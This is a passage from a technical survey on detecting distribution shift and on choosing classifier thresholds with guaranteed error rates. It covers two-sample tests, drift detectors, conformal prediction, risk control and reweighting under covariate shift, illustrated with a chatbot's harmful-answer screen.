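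Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial data with two equally common classes and tested it on sets in which one class made up 10% to 90% of cases. When the true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%, both too close to the even split of the training data. Correcting the network's outputs with EM raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true shares. The matrix method's estimate was probably off because its confusion matrix came from the training cases, on which a network makes fewer mistakes than on new data. Lipton and colleagues compute the matrix from separate held-out cases. EM requires well-calibrated probabilities, whereas the matrix method requires only stable error rates.

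### Testing whether two samples differ

These corrections assume a particular kind of shift, whereas a two-sample test checks only whether the old and new cases could plausibly have come from the same distribution.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is the usual way to check for a shift in a single number, such as the length of an answer. It compares the share of old cases at or below a value $z$ with the share of new cases at or below $z$, for every $z$. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. With 1,000 old cases and 1,000 new ones, a gap above about 6.1 percentage points has less than a 5% chance of arising without a shift.

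With many features, some will exceed that limit by luck. Testing 32 independent features at the 5% level gives an 81% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, here giving 0.16% each, which keeps the overall chance below 5% however the features depend on one another. The gap must then reach about 8.5 points, instead of 6.1, to raise an alarm.

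Testing features one at a time misses changes in how they relate to each other. Suppose half of all answers are long and half are in Spanish, and length and language are unrelated at first. Later, all the long answers are in Spanish and all the short ones are in English. Neither feature's distribution has changed, so no single-feature test can detect the shift.

The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can. It starts from a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two cases are, often $k(a,b)=e^{-\|a-b\|^2/\sigma}$. If $x$ and $\tilde x$ are old cases and $x'$ and $\tilde x'$ new ones, then

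$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=E\,k(x,\tilde x)+E\,k(x',\tilde x')-2\,E\,k(x,x').$$

If the distributions are the same, new cases are on average as similar to old cases as old cases are to each other, and the sum is zero. In the example, with long and Spanish coded as 1, short and English as 0, and $\sigma=1$, the average similarity is 0.468 within the old data, 0.568 within the new data and 0.468 between the two, so the squared discrepancy is 0.10.

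To judge whether an observed value is large, the tester pools the two samples, splits the cases at random into two new groups, recalculates the statistic and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the observed one. Researchers have since used this test to check whether a hosted language model has changed without notice. Its main drawbacks are that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size, and that its power falls when each case has very many features.

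A third approach trains a classifier to tell old cases from new, using half of each sample, and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, so the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with probability one half. With 1,000 test cases, about 53% correct is enough to reject the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The classifier also identifies the cases that look most distinctively new, so a person can examine them.

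### An index from credit scoring

Lenders, who have long had to watch whether this year's applicants resemble those on whom they built a credit score, mostly use something simpler. They sort the old scores into bins, usually ten, and compare each bin's old share $e_i$ with its new share $a_i$. The population stability index is

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}.$$

By convention, a value below 0.1 means no important change, one between 0.1 and 0.25 warrants a closer look, and one above 0.25 counts as a major shift.

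These cut-offs have no fixed false alarm rate because they ignore sample size. If nothing has changed, the index with ten bins averages roughly $9(1/n+1/m)$ for samples of $n$ and $m$ cases. With 100 cases in each sample, that average is 0.18, and the index exceeds 0.1 by chance about five times in six and 0.25 nearly one time in five. With 100,000 cases in each, an index of 0.0004 would be statistically significant, even though it is 250 times smaller than the cut-off of 0.1.

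The index measures the size of a change, which is often more useful than a p-value, but the size that matters depends on the model. If the Spanish share of harmful answers rises from 10% to 21%, an index with one bin per language is 0.096, which counts as stable. But the screen's miss rate rises from 4% to 5.1%, which exceeds the company's limit.

### Detectors for streams

All these tests compare two fixed batches. In 2004, João Gama and colleagues published the Drift Detection Method (DDM) for continuous streams of labelled cases. After $t$ cases, it calculates the error rate so far, $p_t$, and its standard deviation, $s_t=\sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)/t}$, and stores the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from when their sum was lowest. It gives a warning when $p_t+s_t$ reaches $p_{\min}+2s_{\min}$ and signals drift at $p_{\min}+3s_{\min}$. The model then retrains on the cases since the warning.

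This is close to Shewhart's three-sigma rule, with the best past performance as the baseline. But $p_t$ averages over the whole past, so a long good record makes a new problem slower to detect. If the screen has missed 4% of 1,000 labelled harmful answers and the rate rises to 7%, DDM needs about 800 more to declare a drift. After 5,000 answers at 4%, it needs nearly 1,200. The CUSUM chart described earlier needs about 400 in both cases, although someone has to specify the two rates in advance. DDM also has no guaranteed limit on how often it raises false alarms.

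ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, discards the past when it stops being relevant. It keeps a window of recent values between 0 and 1, tries many ways of cutting the window into an older and a newer part, and drops older values whenever the two averages differ by more than

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}},$$

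where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the sizes of the parts and $n=n_0+n_1$. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, with $\delta$ divided by $n$ to pay for the many cuts. If the average has not changed, the probability of a wrong cut at any one step is at most $\delta$. That promise covers each step separately, so over a long stream false alarms can still pile up.

ADWIN can also monitor unlabelled values, such as the screen's scores. The simple formula is very conservative for rare errors. With $\delta$ = 5%, it would require more than 16,000 labelled answers on each side of the cut to distinguish a miss rate of 7% from one of 4%. A version that uses the observed variance requires about 4,000.

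### "Failing Loudly"

By the late 2010s there were many tests but little evidence about which to use on data as complex as images. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran a broad comparison on two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). They altered the test data in ten ways. They added random noise, rotated, shifted or enlarged images, made tiny changes designed to fool a classifier, removed images of one class, or combined such changes. They also varied the strength of the changes, altered 10%, 50% or all of the images, and gave each method between 10 and 10,000 new images.

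Most methods first reduced each image to a few numbers and then tested those. One reduction used an ordinary image classifier's probabilities for the ten classes. Lipton and colleagues had shown that this works for label shift because, if the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible, the distribution of its outputs changes if and only if the label shares change. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that each of the main methods detected at the 5% level.

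| Method | 100 new cases | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities, Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests with Bonferroni | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests with Bonferroni | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained neural network's summary, MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method was also the easiest to apply, since anyone who runs a classifier already has its outputs. It worked well even on changes that were not label shifts. Removing images of one class, which is the kind of change its theory covers, was among the hardest changes to detect, with a detection rate of 40% at 1,000 cases. The average detection rates depend on which changes the researchers simulated, and the individual rates varied widely. With 100 cases, the best method detected 82% of the large shifts and 14% of the small ones.

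Rabanser and colleagues also tested whether a shift was harmful. They took the images that the old-versus-new classifier labeled as new with the most confidence, looked up their true labels, and checked the original model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this separated harmful shifts from harmless ones with a hundredth to a thousandth of the labels that a full check would need. However, it gives a biased estimate of the model's risk on the new population, because the most unusual images do not represent that whole population.

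In two notable cases, the tests detected a shift that did no harm. In the first, a model trained on photographs of objects from one half of a turntable's rotation did not lose accuracy on photographs from the other half. In the second, MNIST's training and test sets, supposedly random splits of the same data, differed (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰) because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

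These results come from small images and artificial changes. In 2024, Ali Kore and colleagues tested three detection methods on changes in real chest X-rays, including the change that came with COVID-19. Detection depended heavily on the sample size and on which patient features had changed, and the model's performance was a poor indicator of data drift. Dolin and colleagues still list choosing a test for data with many features as an open problem.

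### A rejection is not a fall in performance

The slanted sixes illustrate a general difficulty. Real samples from different months never come from exactly the same distribution, and tests detect smaller differences as the samples grow. With a million answers on each side, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects when the two cumulative distributions differ by 0.2 percentage points at any value. For a chatbot that gives hundreds of thousands of answers a day, the test would reject almost every week because of holidays, school terms and the news.

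Changes in the data can even improve a model's performance. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) show an example with *dashi*, an open-source Python library they built for health data. Popular monitoring tools such as Evidently AI compare a current batch with one reference batch, column by column. dashi compares all batches with one another, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. It then draws a map on which similar months lie close together.

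Fernández-Narro and colleagues applied it to the notes of 2.6 million emergency calls in the Valencia region from 2014 to 2025. The map separated the earliest data, recorded before a change of protocol and record system, from the rest. It also separated warm months from cold ones and showed a marked change in March 2020. The library's second part trains a model on each period and tests it on all the others. Models trained only on the earliest data did worst, but all models did unusually well on calls from 2020, because the lockdown had removed much of the usual variety of accidents and routine emergencies and so made the remaining calls easier to classify.

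The distances alone would have suggested a problem in 2020. The performance matrix corrected that impression, but it requires labels. It also describes models that dashi trains itself, so it shows how well a task carries over from one period to another but does not measure the risk of the hospital's own model. dashi does not set alarm thresholds yet, though its developers plan to derive them from further studies.

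The opposite error, in which a test misses a shift that ruins a model, is worse. In an example from Ben-David's chapter, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label depends only on the 100th decimal digit. The old and new data differ only in that digit. No classifier that uses a simple cut-off can tell them apart, yet a model that was always right on the old data gets every new example wrong.

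Suppose users find a trick that raises the screen's miss rate from 4% to 7%. The newly missed answers get low scores, like the harmless ones. If harmful answers are 1% of the traffic, only 3 answers in 10,000 have moved from above the threshold to below it. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the scores would need about 40 million answers in each of its two samples to detect this change, while CUSUM detects the rise in the miss rate with about 400 labelled harmful answers.

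## 2002 to 2022: Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

The company can use labelled answers to detect a trick like this one after launch, but it also needs them before launch to choose its threshold. The methods for choosing a threshold grew out of the slightly different problem of giving each prediction a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing their solution, conformal prediction, in the late 1990s. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos, Vovk and others published split conformal prediction, now the most widely used version. Over the next twenty years statisticians extended the idea from sets of labels to any bounded loss.

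### Sets that contain the right label

Suppose the company has a model that sorts blocked answers by type of harm, such as fraud, hacking or weapons, so that each reaches the right reviewer. The model gives every type a probability, but these probabilities may be badly wrong. The company therefore wants a list of types for each answer, and the list should include the true type for at least 95% of answers. With $\alpha$ as the permitted error rate, split conformal prediction works as follows:

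1. Train the model on separate data.
2. Choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when label $y$ fits input $x$ badly. A common choice is one minus the model's probability for $y$.
3. Calculate the score of each of the $n$ calibration cases with its true label, and sort the scores.
4. Let $\hat q$ be the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new case, list every label whose score is at most $\hat q$.

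With 1,000 calibration cases and $\alpha$ = 5%, $\hat q$ is the 951st smallest score. If that score is 0.92, the list includes every type with a probability of at least 8%. For an answer that the model rates as 55% fraud, 30% hacking and 10% weapons, the list includes all three.

The proof applies the rank argument from the first section to the score of the new case with its true label. The list contains the true type exactly when that score ranks 951st or lower among the 1,001. If the cases are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the probability of this is 951/1,001, or 95.005%. In general, coverage under these conditions lies between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$, and ties can only raise it. The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the model or the data it learned from.

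The $n+1$ in step 4 matters most for small calibration sets. With 20 cases, the ordinary 95% quantile is the 19th smallest score, and using it as the threshold includes the true label with probability 19/21, or 90.5%. The corrected rule uses the 20th smallest score and reaches 95.2%. With fewer than 19 cases, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, so the prediction set must include every label to keep the guarantee.

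Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for training the model, because some are set aside for calibration. Full conformal prediction uses all the data for both purposes. It adds the new case to the training data with each possible label in turn and retrains the model every time, which takes far too much computation for a large neural network.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show in their textbook that the same list comes out of a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate label $y$, the conformal p-value is the share of scores, counting the new one, that are at least as high as the new one:

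$$p(y)=\frac{1+\#\{i:S_i\ge s(x_{\text{new}},y)\}}{n+1}.$$

If $y$ is the true label and the cases are exchangeable, the probability that $p(y)\le\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The list contains every label with a p-value above $\alpha$. In the example, the label "weapons" has a score of 0.90. If 60 calibration scores are at least that high, its p-value is 61/1,001, or 6.1%, and it stays on the list.

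A score can also measure how unusual an input is, without any label. The p-value then tests whether the new answer looks like those in the calibration set. A single low p-value is weak evidence of a change, since about one answer in twenty gets a p-value below 5% even when nothing has changed. The p-values of different new answers are also not independent, because they share a calibration set. If that set contains few strange answers by chance, many new ones will look strange.

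### A confidence bound at every threshold

A list of labels either includes the correct one or doesn't, but some omissions are more serious than others. Bates and colleagues give the example of a model that reads MRI scans, where wrongly leaving "stroke" off the list has a loss of 100 and wrongly leaving off "normal" has a loss of 0.1. Their risk-controlling prediction sets limit the expected loss instead of the error rate.

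The method needs a dial $\lambda$ that makes the system more cautious as it rises, and a loss that never rises with it. For the screen, let $\lambda$ be one minus the threshold, so that $\lambda=1$ blocks everything and misses nothing. The company picks a limit $\alpha$ and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, and then proceeds as follows:

1. For each $\lambda$, calculate the average loss on the calibration set.
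2. From that average, calculate an upper bound $\hat R^+(\lambda)$ that is at or above the true risk $R(\lambda)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.
3. Start at the most cautious setting and relax it for as long as the bound stays below $\alpha$. Use the last setting reached, $\hat\lambda$.

With independent draws, $\hat\lambda$ meets the stricter of the two guarantees in the first section, $P(R(\hat\lambda)\le\alpha)\ge1-\delta$.

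Looking at a thousand thresholds doesn't weaken the guarantee, even though each bound has its own chance of being wrong. Only one bound has to be right, although nobody knows in advance which one. Let $\lambda^*$ be the setting at which the true risk is exactly $\alpha$. If the company ends up with a risk above $\alpha$, it must have relaxed the dial past $\lambda^*$, which it does only if the bound at $\lambda^*$ fell below $\alpha$. But the true risk there is $\alpha$, so that bound was wrong, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

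Any valid bound can be used in step 2. For the screen at 95% confidence, the exact binomial bound gives the 38 permitted misses calculated earlier, and Hoeffding's simple formula gives 11. Hoeffding also proved a sharper inequality, which accounts for how far the average loss is from one half and allows a total loss of 34. Combining it with a later inequality by Bentkus raises that to 35. A company with graded losses can't use the binomial bound, but it can use this combined bound and allow 35 instead of 11.

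For graded losses, Bates and colleagues recommend the betting bound of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. As in Ville's construction, a separate gambler bets against each candidate risk $R$, and the company discards $R$ if the gambler's capital passes $1/\delta$. Here the gambler bets that the true risk is below $R$, and a case with loss $L$ multiplies the capital by $1-\nu(L-R)$, where the stake $\nu$ depends only on earlier cases. The stake is larger when past losses have varied little, so the bound is tight when most losses are similar. In Bates and colleagues' simulations, the bound beat the alternatives on every graded distribution they tried.

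### Testing thresholds as hypotheses

Some risks can rise or fall as the threshold increases. Suppose the company also wants at most 20% of blocked answers to be harmless. Raising the threshold releases some answers, so the harmless share of blocked answers falls if those released are mostly harmless and rises if they are mostly harmful. With such a risk, the company could pass $\lambda^*$ more than once, and the proof above fails.

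Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, drop the requirement by treating each setting as a separate hypothesis:

1. Before looking at the calibration data, write down a finite list of settings $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N$.
2. For each setting, take as the null hypothesis that its risk exceeds $\alpha$. Calculate a p-value: a limit on the probability of an average loss as low as the observed one if that hypothesis is true.
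3. Apply a correction for multiple testing that keeps the probability of even one false rejection below $\delta$. The Bonferroni correction keeps the settings with a p-value of at most $\delta/N$.
4. Use any setting that survives.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every surviving setting has a risk within the limit. This follows directly because certifying a bad setting is a false rejection. Because the guarantee covers all survivors together, the company can use the same data to choose among them, for example by taking the one that blocks the fewest harmless answers. Sometimes no setting survives, which means the data do not support any of them.

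The correction can be expensive. With 100 thresholds and $\delta$ = 5%, Bonferroni demands a p-value of 0.05% from each, and the permitted misses fall from 38 to 28. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, show a more extreme case, in which a model describes images and a filter removes its doubtful claims. They had 400 calibration cases and up to 20,000 candidate thresholds, and the correction loosened their 10% limit to 17%. By the same formula, a list of 100 thresholds fixed in advance would have loosened it to 13.9%. (They call their method conformal risk control, but the guarantee is the one described here.)

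When one end of the dial is clearly safer, fixed-sequence testing avoids most of this penalty. The company tests from the most cautious setting to the least, gives each test the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. It certifies a bad setting only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which has probability at most $\delta$. For the screen's miss rate, this brings the allowance back to 38. Any order chosen without using the calibration data gives a valid result, though a poor order can make the chosen setting more cautious than necessary.

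The method also allows a choice among several screens. Suppose the company wants to pick the best of five candidates using the same 1,000 answers. If it calibrates each at 95% confidence and keeps the most convenient one, the chance of a bad choice could approach 25%. Running five fixed sequences, each with $\delta$ = 1%, restores the 95% guarantee. The limit for each screen is then only slightly stricter, at 34 misses in the 1,000 instead of 38.

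### Bounding the expected loss

Conformal risk control returns to the average guarantee of conformal prediction and extends it to other losses. Angelopoulos and colleagues require a loss that never exceeds some maximum $B$ and never rises as $\lambda$ rises, and a most cautious setting whose loss is always within the limit. The algorithm has two steps:

1. For each $\lambda$, calculate the average calibration loss $\hat R_n(\lambda)$.
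2. Choose the least cautious setting that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The second term counts the new case as having the worst possible loss. For the screen, $B=1$ and the condition becomes (misses + 1)/1,001 ≤ 5%, which allows 49 misses. With graded losses, the total loss may reach 49.05. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new case is at most $\alpha$.

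To see why, suppose the company knew the new case's loss at every setting. It could then choose $\lambda'$, the least cautious setting at which the average of all 1,001 losses is at most $\alpha$. This choice depends on the 1,001 cases but not on their order, so the new case is equally likely to be any one of them, and its expected loss at $\lambda'$ is at most $\alpha$. The real rule counts the new case's loss as 1, which is at least as high as the true loss, so it never picks a less cautious setting than $\lambda'$. Since more caution cannot raise the loss, the expected loss under the real rule is also at most $\alpha$.

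The method keeps the expected loss close to the limit $\alpha$. If the cases are independent and the loss does not jump at predictable settings, the expected loss is at least $\alpha-2B/(n+1)$, or 4.8% for the screen. For a yes-or-no loss it is at least 4.9%. Angelopoulos and colleagues also tested the method on a model that names the objects in everyday photographs, using 4,000 calibration photographs and a limit of 10% on the share of objects missed. Over 1,000 random splits, the mean share missed was 9.96%, with a standard deviation of 0.52 points. That is about half the spread in their polyp experiment, which had a quarter as many calibration images.

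The rule fails badly if the loss can rise with $\lambda$. Suppose $\lambda$ can take an enormous number of values, and at nearly all of them each case independently has a 90% chance of loss 1. At some of these values, all 1,000 calibration cases have loss 0 by luck. The rule accepts one of them, and the new case still has a 90% chance of loss 1.

One repair replaces each case's loss at $\lambda$ with its highest loss at any setting at least as cautious. This restores the guarantee, but the threshold may be far too strict. Making the same replacement for the average loss is less strict, but it gives only an asymptotic guarantee, as *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes.

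Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, instead examines how much the choice of setting depends on any single case. If adding or removing a case changes the expected loss by at most $\beta$ on average, then a method that would keep the risk at $\alpha-\beta$ with full knowledge keeps it at $\alpha$ without that knowledge. The resulting bound is weak when only the range of the losses is known. With 1,000 cases and 101 possible settings, it allows the risk to exceed the 5% limit by 7.5 percentage points. The bound is much better for a model that abstains when its confidence is low. The excess is then at most $2\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)E[K]/(n+1)$, where $K$ is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking when one case is removed. If $K$ averages 3, that is about 0.6 points. In practice the user has to estimate $K$ by resampling the data, so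 the guarantee is not exact.

### What 38 buys that 49 does not

The table compares the rules for 1,000 independent harmful answers and a 5% limit. The last two columns show what happens over many calibration sets if the company always uses the full allowance.

| Rule | Misses allowed | Mean true miss rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 49 | 5.0% | 48% |
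| Exact binomial bound, 95% confidence | 38 | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, 95% confidence | 35 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| Hoeffding's simple bound, 95% confidence | 11 | 1.2% | below one in ten billion |

Allowing 11 fewer misses reduces the chance of an unlucky threshold from about one in two to less than one in twenty. Allowing a further 27 fewer adds protection the company didn't ask for and blocks many more harmless answers.

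The choice between 49 and 38 depends on who bears the consequences. A vendor that calibrates a separate screen for each of 200 customers can reasonably promise an average, because its overall miss rate will be close to 5%. But about 96 of those customers will have a screen above the limit, compared with about nine under the exact bound, and the average may not reassure them. A company with a single screen has nothing to average over, so it should use 38. Labelling more answers brings the two allowances closer together as percentages. With 10,000 answers, they are 499 and about 463, or 5.0% and 4.6%.

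Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, found the same difference for risk measures that give extra weight to the worst cases. For tumour images, Huang required the risk to stay within its limit for at least 80% of calibration sets. Thresholds based on a confidence bound met this requirement, but thresholds with only an average guarantee did not.

None of these figures holds if the traffic changes. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* that such methods set the threshold once and assume that the distribution stays fixed.

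### Valid and useless

A common objection is that the guarantee holds for any model, even a worthless one. Suppose the screen gives every answer a random score between 0 and 1. The 50th lowest score among 1,000 harmful answers is then about 0.05. With that threshold, the screen misses about 5% of harmful answers, as guaranteed, but it also blocks about 95% of harmless ones.

The objection is correct, but it is only a reason not to treat the guarantee as a sign of quality. A company should report both the miss rate and the share of harmless answers blocked, since only the second measures the model's usefulness. For lists of labels, the equivalent measure is the length of the list. Huang notes that small models tend to produce lists too long to be informative, and proposes sending a large model the inputs on which the small model is unlikely to agree with it.

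Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the score used above, one minus the probability of the true label, gives the shortest lists on average, but the lists include the true label too rarely in hard cases and more often than necessary in easy ones. An alternative score adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one. This makes the lists longer in hard cases and brings their coverage closer to the target.

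### Why no method can promise it for every case

The company would ideally like to say more: that for each particular text, the chance of a miss is at most 5%. In the language of prediction sets, this is conditional coverage,

$$P\big(Y\in C(X)\mid X=x\big)\ge1-\alpha\quad\text{for every }x.$$

Vovk (2012), Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman (2014), and Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues (2021) proved versions of the result that, when no single input has a positive probability of occurring, a method can achieve this for all distributions only by giving trivial answers. When the label is a number, for example, the intervals must have infinite expected length.

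The reasoning can be applied to the screen with any text that has never appeared, such as a recipe for lentil soup. The 1,000 calibration answers are consistent with harmful answers being exactly what they seem. They are also consistent with one in a billion harmful answers being a coded message that looks like this recipe, because a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly not include it. In the second case, the screen must block the recipe with a probability of at least 95%. The data cannot distinguish the two cases, so the screen must do the same in the first. This holds for every other text, so the screen has to block nearly everything.

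Barber and colleagues showed that it hardly helps to limit the guarantee to groups of a reasonable size without naming them. Suppose the miss rate must be at most 5% in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of harmful answers. An overall miss rate of 0.5% would achieve this, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, its rate would be at most 5%. They proved that no method can do substantially better than this crude solution. With 1,000 answers, an overall limit of 0.5% allows 4 misses, compared with 49 under a limit of 5%.

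### Guarantees for groups named in advance

A guarantee for each group becomes possible once the company specifies which groups it cares about. The simplest approach is to calibrate each group separately. If 900 of the 1,000 answers are in English and 100 are in Spanish, conformal risk control allows up to 44 misses among the English answers and up to 4 among the Spanish ones. The expected miss rate is then at most 5% in each language.

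Because the sample is smaller, the true Spanish miss rate now varies more between calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points compared with 0.7 for the full 1,000. Under the exact bound at 95% confidence, the company can allow only one Spanish miss. For a language with fewer than 19 labelled answers, the screen has to block every answer.

The true label can also define the groups. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a medical classifier that must be right for 95% of patients with cancer and for 95% of patients without it. The bound on the screen's miss rate is already a guarantee of this kind, since it covers only harmful answers.

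Separate calibration becomes awkward when groups overlap. An answer may be in Spanish, concern medicine and be very long. The company could apply the strictest of the three thresholds, but would then block more than it needs to. Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès (2025), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, offer a better solution. They start from the fact that conditional coverage at exactly $1-\alpha$ is equivalent to

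$$E\big[f(X)\,\big(\mathbf 1\{Y\in C(X)\}-(1-\alpha)\big)\big]=0$$

for every function $f$ of the input. No method can achieve this for all functions, but one can for a limited family that the user picks. If the family contains only constants, the condition is ordinary marginal coverage. If it contains a function for each group, equal to 1 inside the group and 0 outside, the condition gives the right coverage in every group, however much they overlap.

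To achieve this, the method lets the cut-off depend on the input. For the three overlapping groups, the cut-off would be a base value plus separate adjustments for Spanish, medicine and length. A quantile regression fits these numbers to the calibration scores and a trial score for the new case, so that the new case is treated the same way as the old ones, as in the rank argument. The more functions the family contains, the more calibration data the method needs to avoid very long lists. The family can also include smooth functions of the input, such as a gradual trend with answer length. This lets the user ask for a guarantee that is stronger than one for the whole population but weaker than the unattainable one for each case.

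## 2019 to 2026: Guarantees when the data change

All the guarantees so far require new harmful answers to be exchangeable with the 1,000 in the calibration set. Suppose the company set its threshold in spring so that the screen missed 5% of harmful answers, when 10% of harmful answers were in Spanish. By autumn, 40% are. If the screen still misses 3.75% of harmful English answers and 16.25% of harmful Spanish ones, its overall miss rate is now 8.75%.

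Statisticians have three main ways to keep part of the guarantee. If the company knows how the inputs changed, it can reweight the old cases. If it knows only that the change was small, it can bound how much the guarantee weakens. If it knows neither but gets labels quickly, it can keep correcting the threshold, though this guarantees only the long-run average.

### Reweighting the calibration set

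The rank argument gives each of the 1,001 answers the same chance of being the new one. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, replaced these equal chances with unequal ones. Let $w(x)$ be the importance weight defined earlier, which measures how much more common an input has become. If someone shuffles the $n$ calibration cases together with the new case, the probability that case $i$ is the new one is

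$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1}w(x_j)}.$$

The cut-off for a prediction set is then the $1-\alpha$ quantile of a weighted distribution, which gives each calibration score probability $p_i$ and an infinitely high score the remaining probability $p_{n+1}$. The set contains every label whose score is at most the cut-off. If the weights are correct and only the inputs have shifted, the set contains the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

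The calibration answers that the screen misses and the new answer may together make up at most 5% of the total weight. With equal weights, this allows 49 misses, as before. With the earlier weights for the Spanish shift (2/3 for English, 4 for Spanish) and a new answer in Spanish, the missed answers may weigh up to 46.2 in total, which allows, for example, 18 English misses and 8 Spanish ones. In that case, the company has to lower its threshold until the screen misses only 26 of the old answers instead of 49.

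Reweighting also makes the result less stable, as if the calibration set had shrunk to the effective sample size mentioned earlier, which for weights on any scale is

$$\hat n=\frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

If half of 1,000 cases have weight 3 and half have weight 1, the effective sample size $\hat n$ is 2,000²/5,000 = 800. When Tibshirani and colleagues tested this rule of thumb, the coverage of their weighted intervals varied almost exactly as much as that of ordinary intervals calibrated on $\hat n$ cases without a shift.

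They used 1,503 noise measurements of NASA wing sections, each with five features. In each of 5,000 random splits, they fitted a linear model on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter, and drew a shifted test set from the rest by favouring certain values of two features. Ordinary intervals with a 90% coverage target covered 90.2% of unshifted cases but only 82.2% of shifted ones. Weighting with the true weights raised coverage of the shifted cases to 90.8%, and using weights estimated by a classifier trained to distinguish old cases from new raised it to 91.0%.

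This was an easy test for estimated weights. The data had only five features, and one of the two classifiers, logistic regression, had exactly the right form for the shift. The other, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of 100% that a case was new, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers had to clip its probabilities to between 1% and 99%. Estimating weights is much harder for text. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says the difficulty of computing such quantities in high-dimensional spaces has held back the practical use of conformal methods under shift.

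Errors in the weights also make the guarantee inaccurate. If the company believes that 25% of harmful answers are now in Spanish when the true share is 40%, its reweighted threshold misses about 6.4% of harmful answers. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* proves a risk bound for known weights that never exceed some maximum, but leaves a finite-sample guarantee for estimated weights to future work.

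Tibshirani and colleagues point out a case where the company can compute the weights without knowing the density of texts. If the shift changes only the mix of a simple variable such as language, and the texts within each language have the same distribution as before, the weights depend only on the old and new shares of each language. The company can count those, but it still has to assume that Spanish answers in autumn resemble Spanish answers in spring.

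Weights cannot help with inputs that the calibration distribution never produced. If the chatbot launches in Brazil and the old traffic contained no Portuguese, the company has to block every Portuguese answer to keep its guarantee. Rare inputs cause a milder problem. In the earlier example with ten Spanish answers among the 1,000, a new Spanish answer takes up so much of the permitted weight that the threshold may miss up to 19 English answers but no Spanish ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses weights to adapt to mild shifts and raises an alarm when inputs fall too far outside the old range.

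The new inputs may also depend on the calibration data, for example when a model keeps learning from its own results and so changes which cases it sees next. The 2019 method assumes this does not happen. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes weights for such feedback. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) seeks the stricter guarantee, which holds with a chosen confidence, and its tests include breast cancer diagnosis.

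### Bounding the damage

A company that can't calculate the weights may still know that its traffic changes slowly. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out how much coverage such a change can cost. Their weights $w_i$, between 0 and 1, express how far the user trusts each old case, and the user fixes them before seeing the data. Let $Z$ be the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and $Z^i$ the same sequence with case $i$ and the new case swapped. Coverage falls below $1-\alpha$ by at most

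$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z,Z^i)}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i}.$$

The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. When the data are exchangeable, swapping two cases leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the bound is zero. Unlike estimated importance weights, these fixed weights therefore do not reduce coverage when there is no shift.

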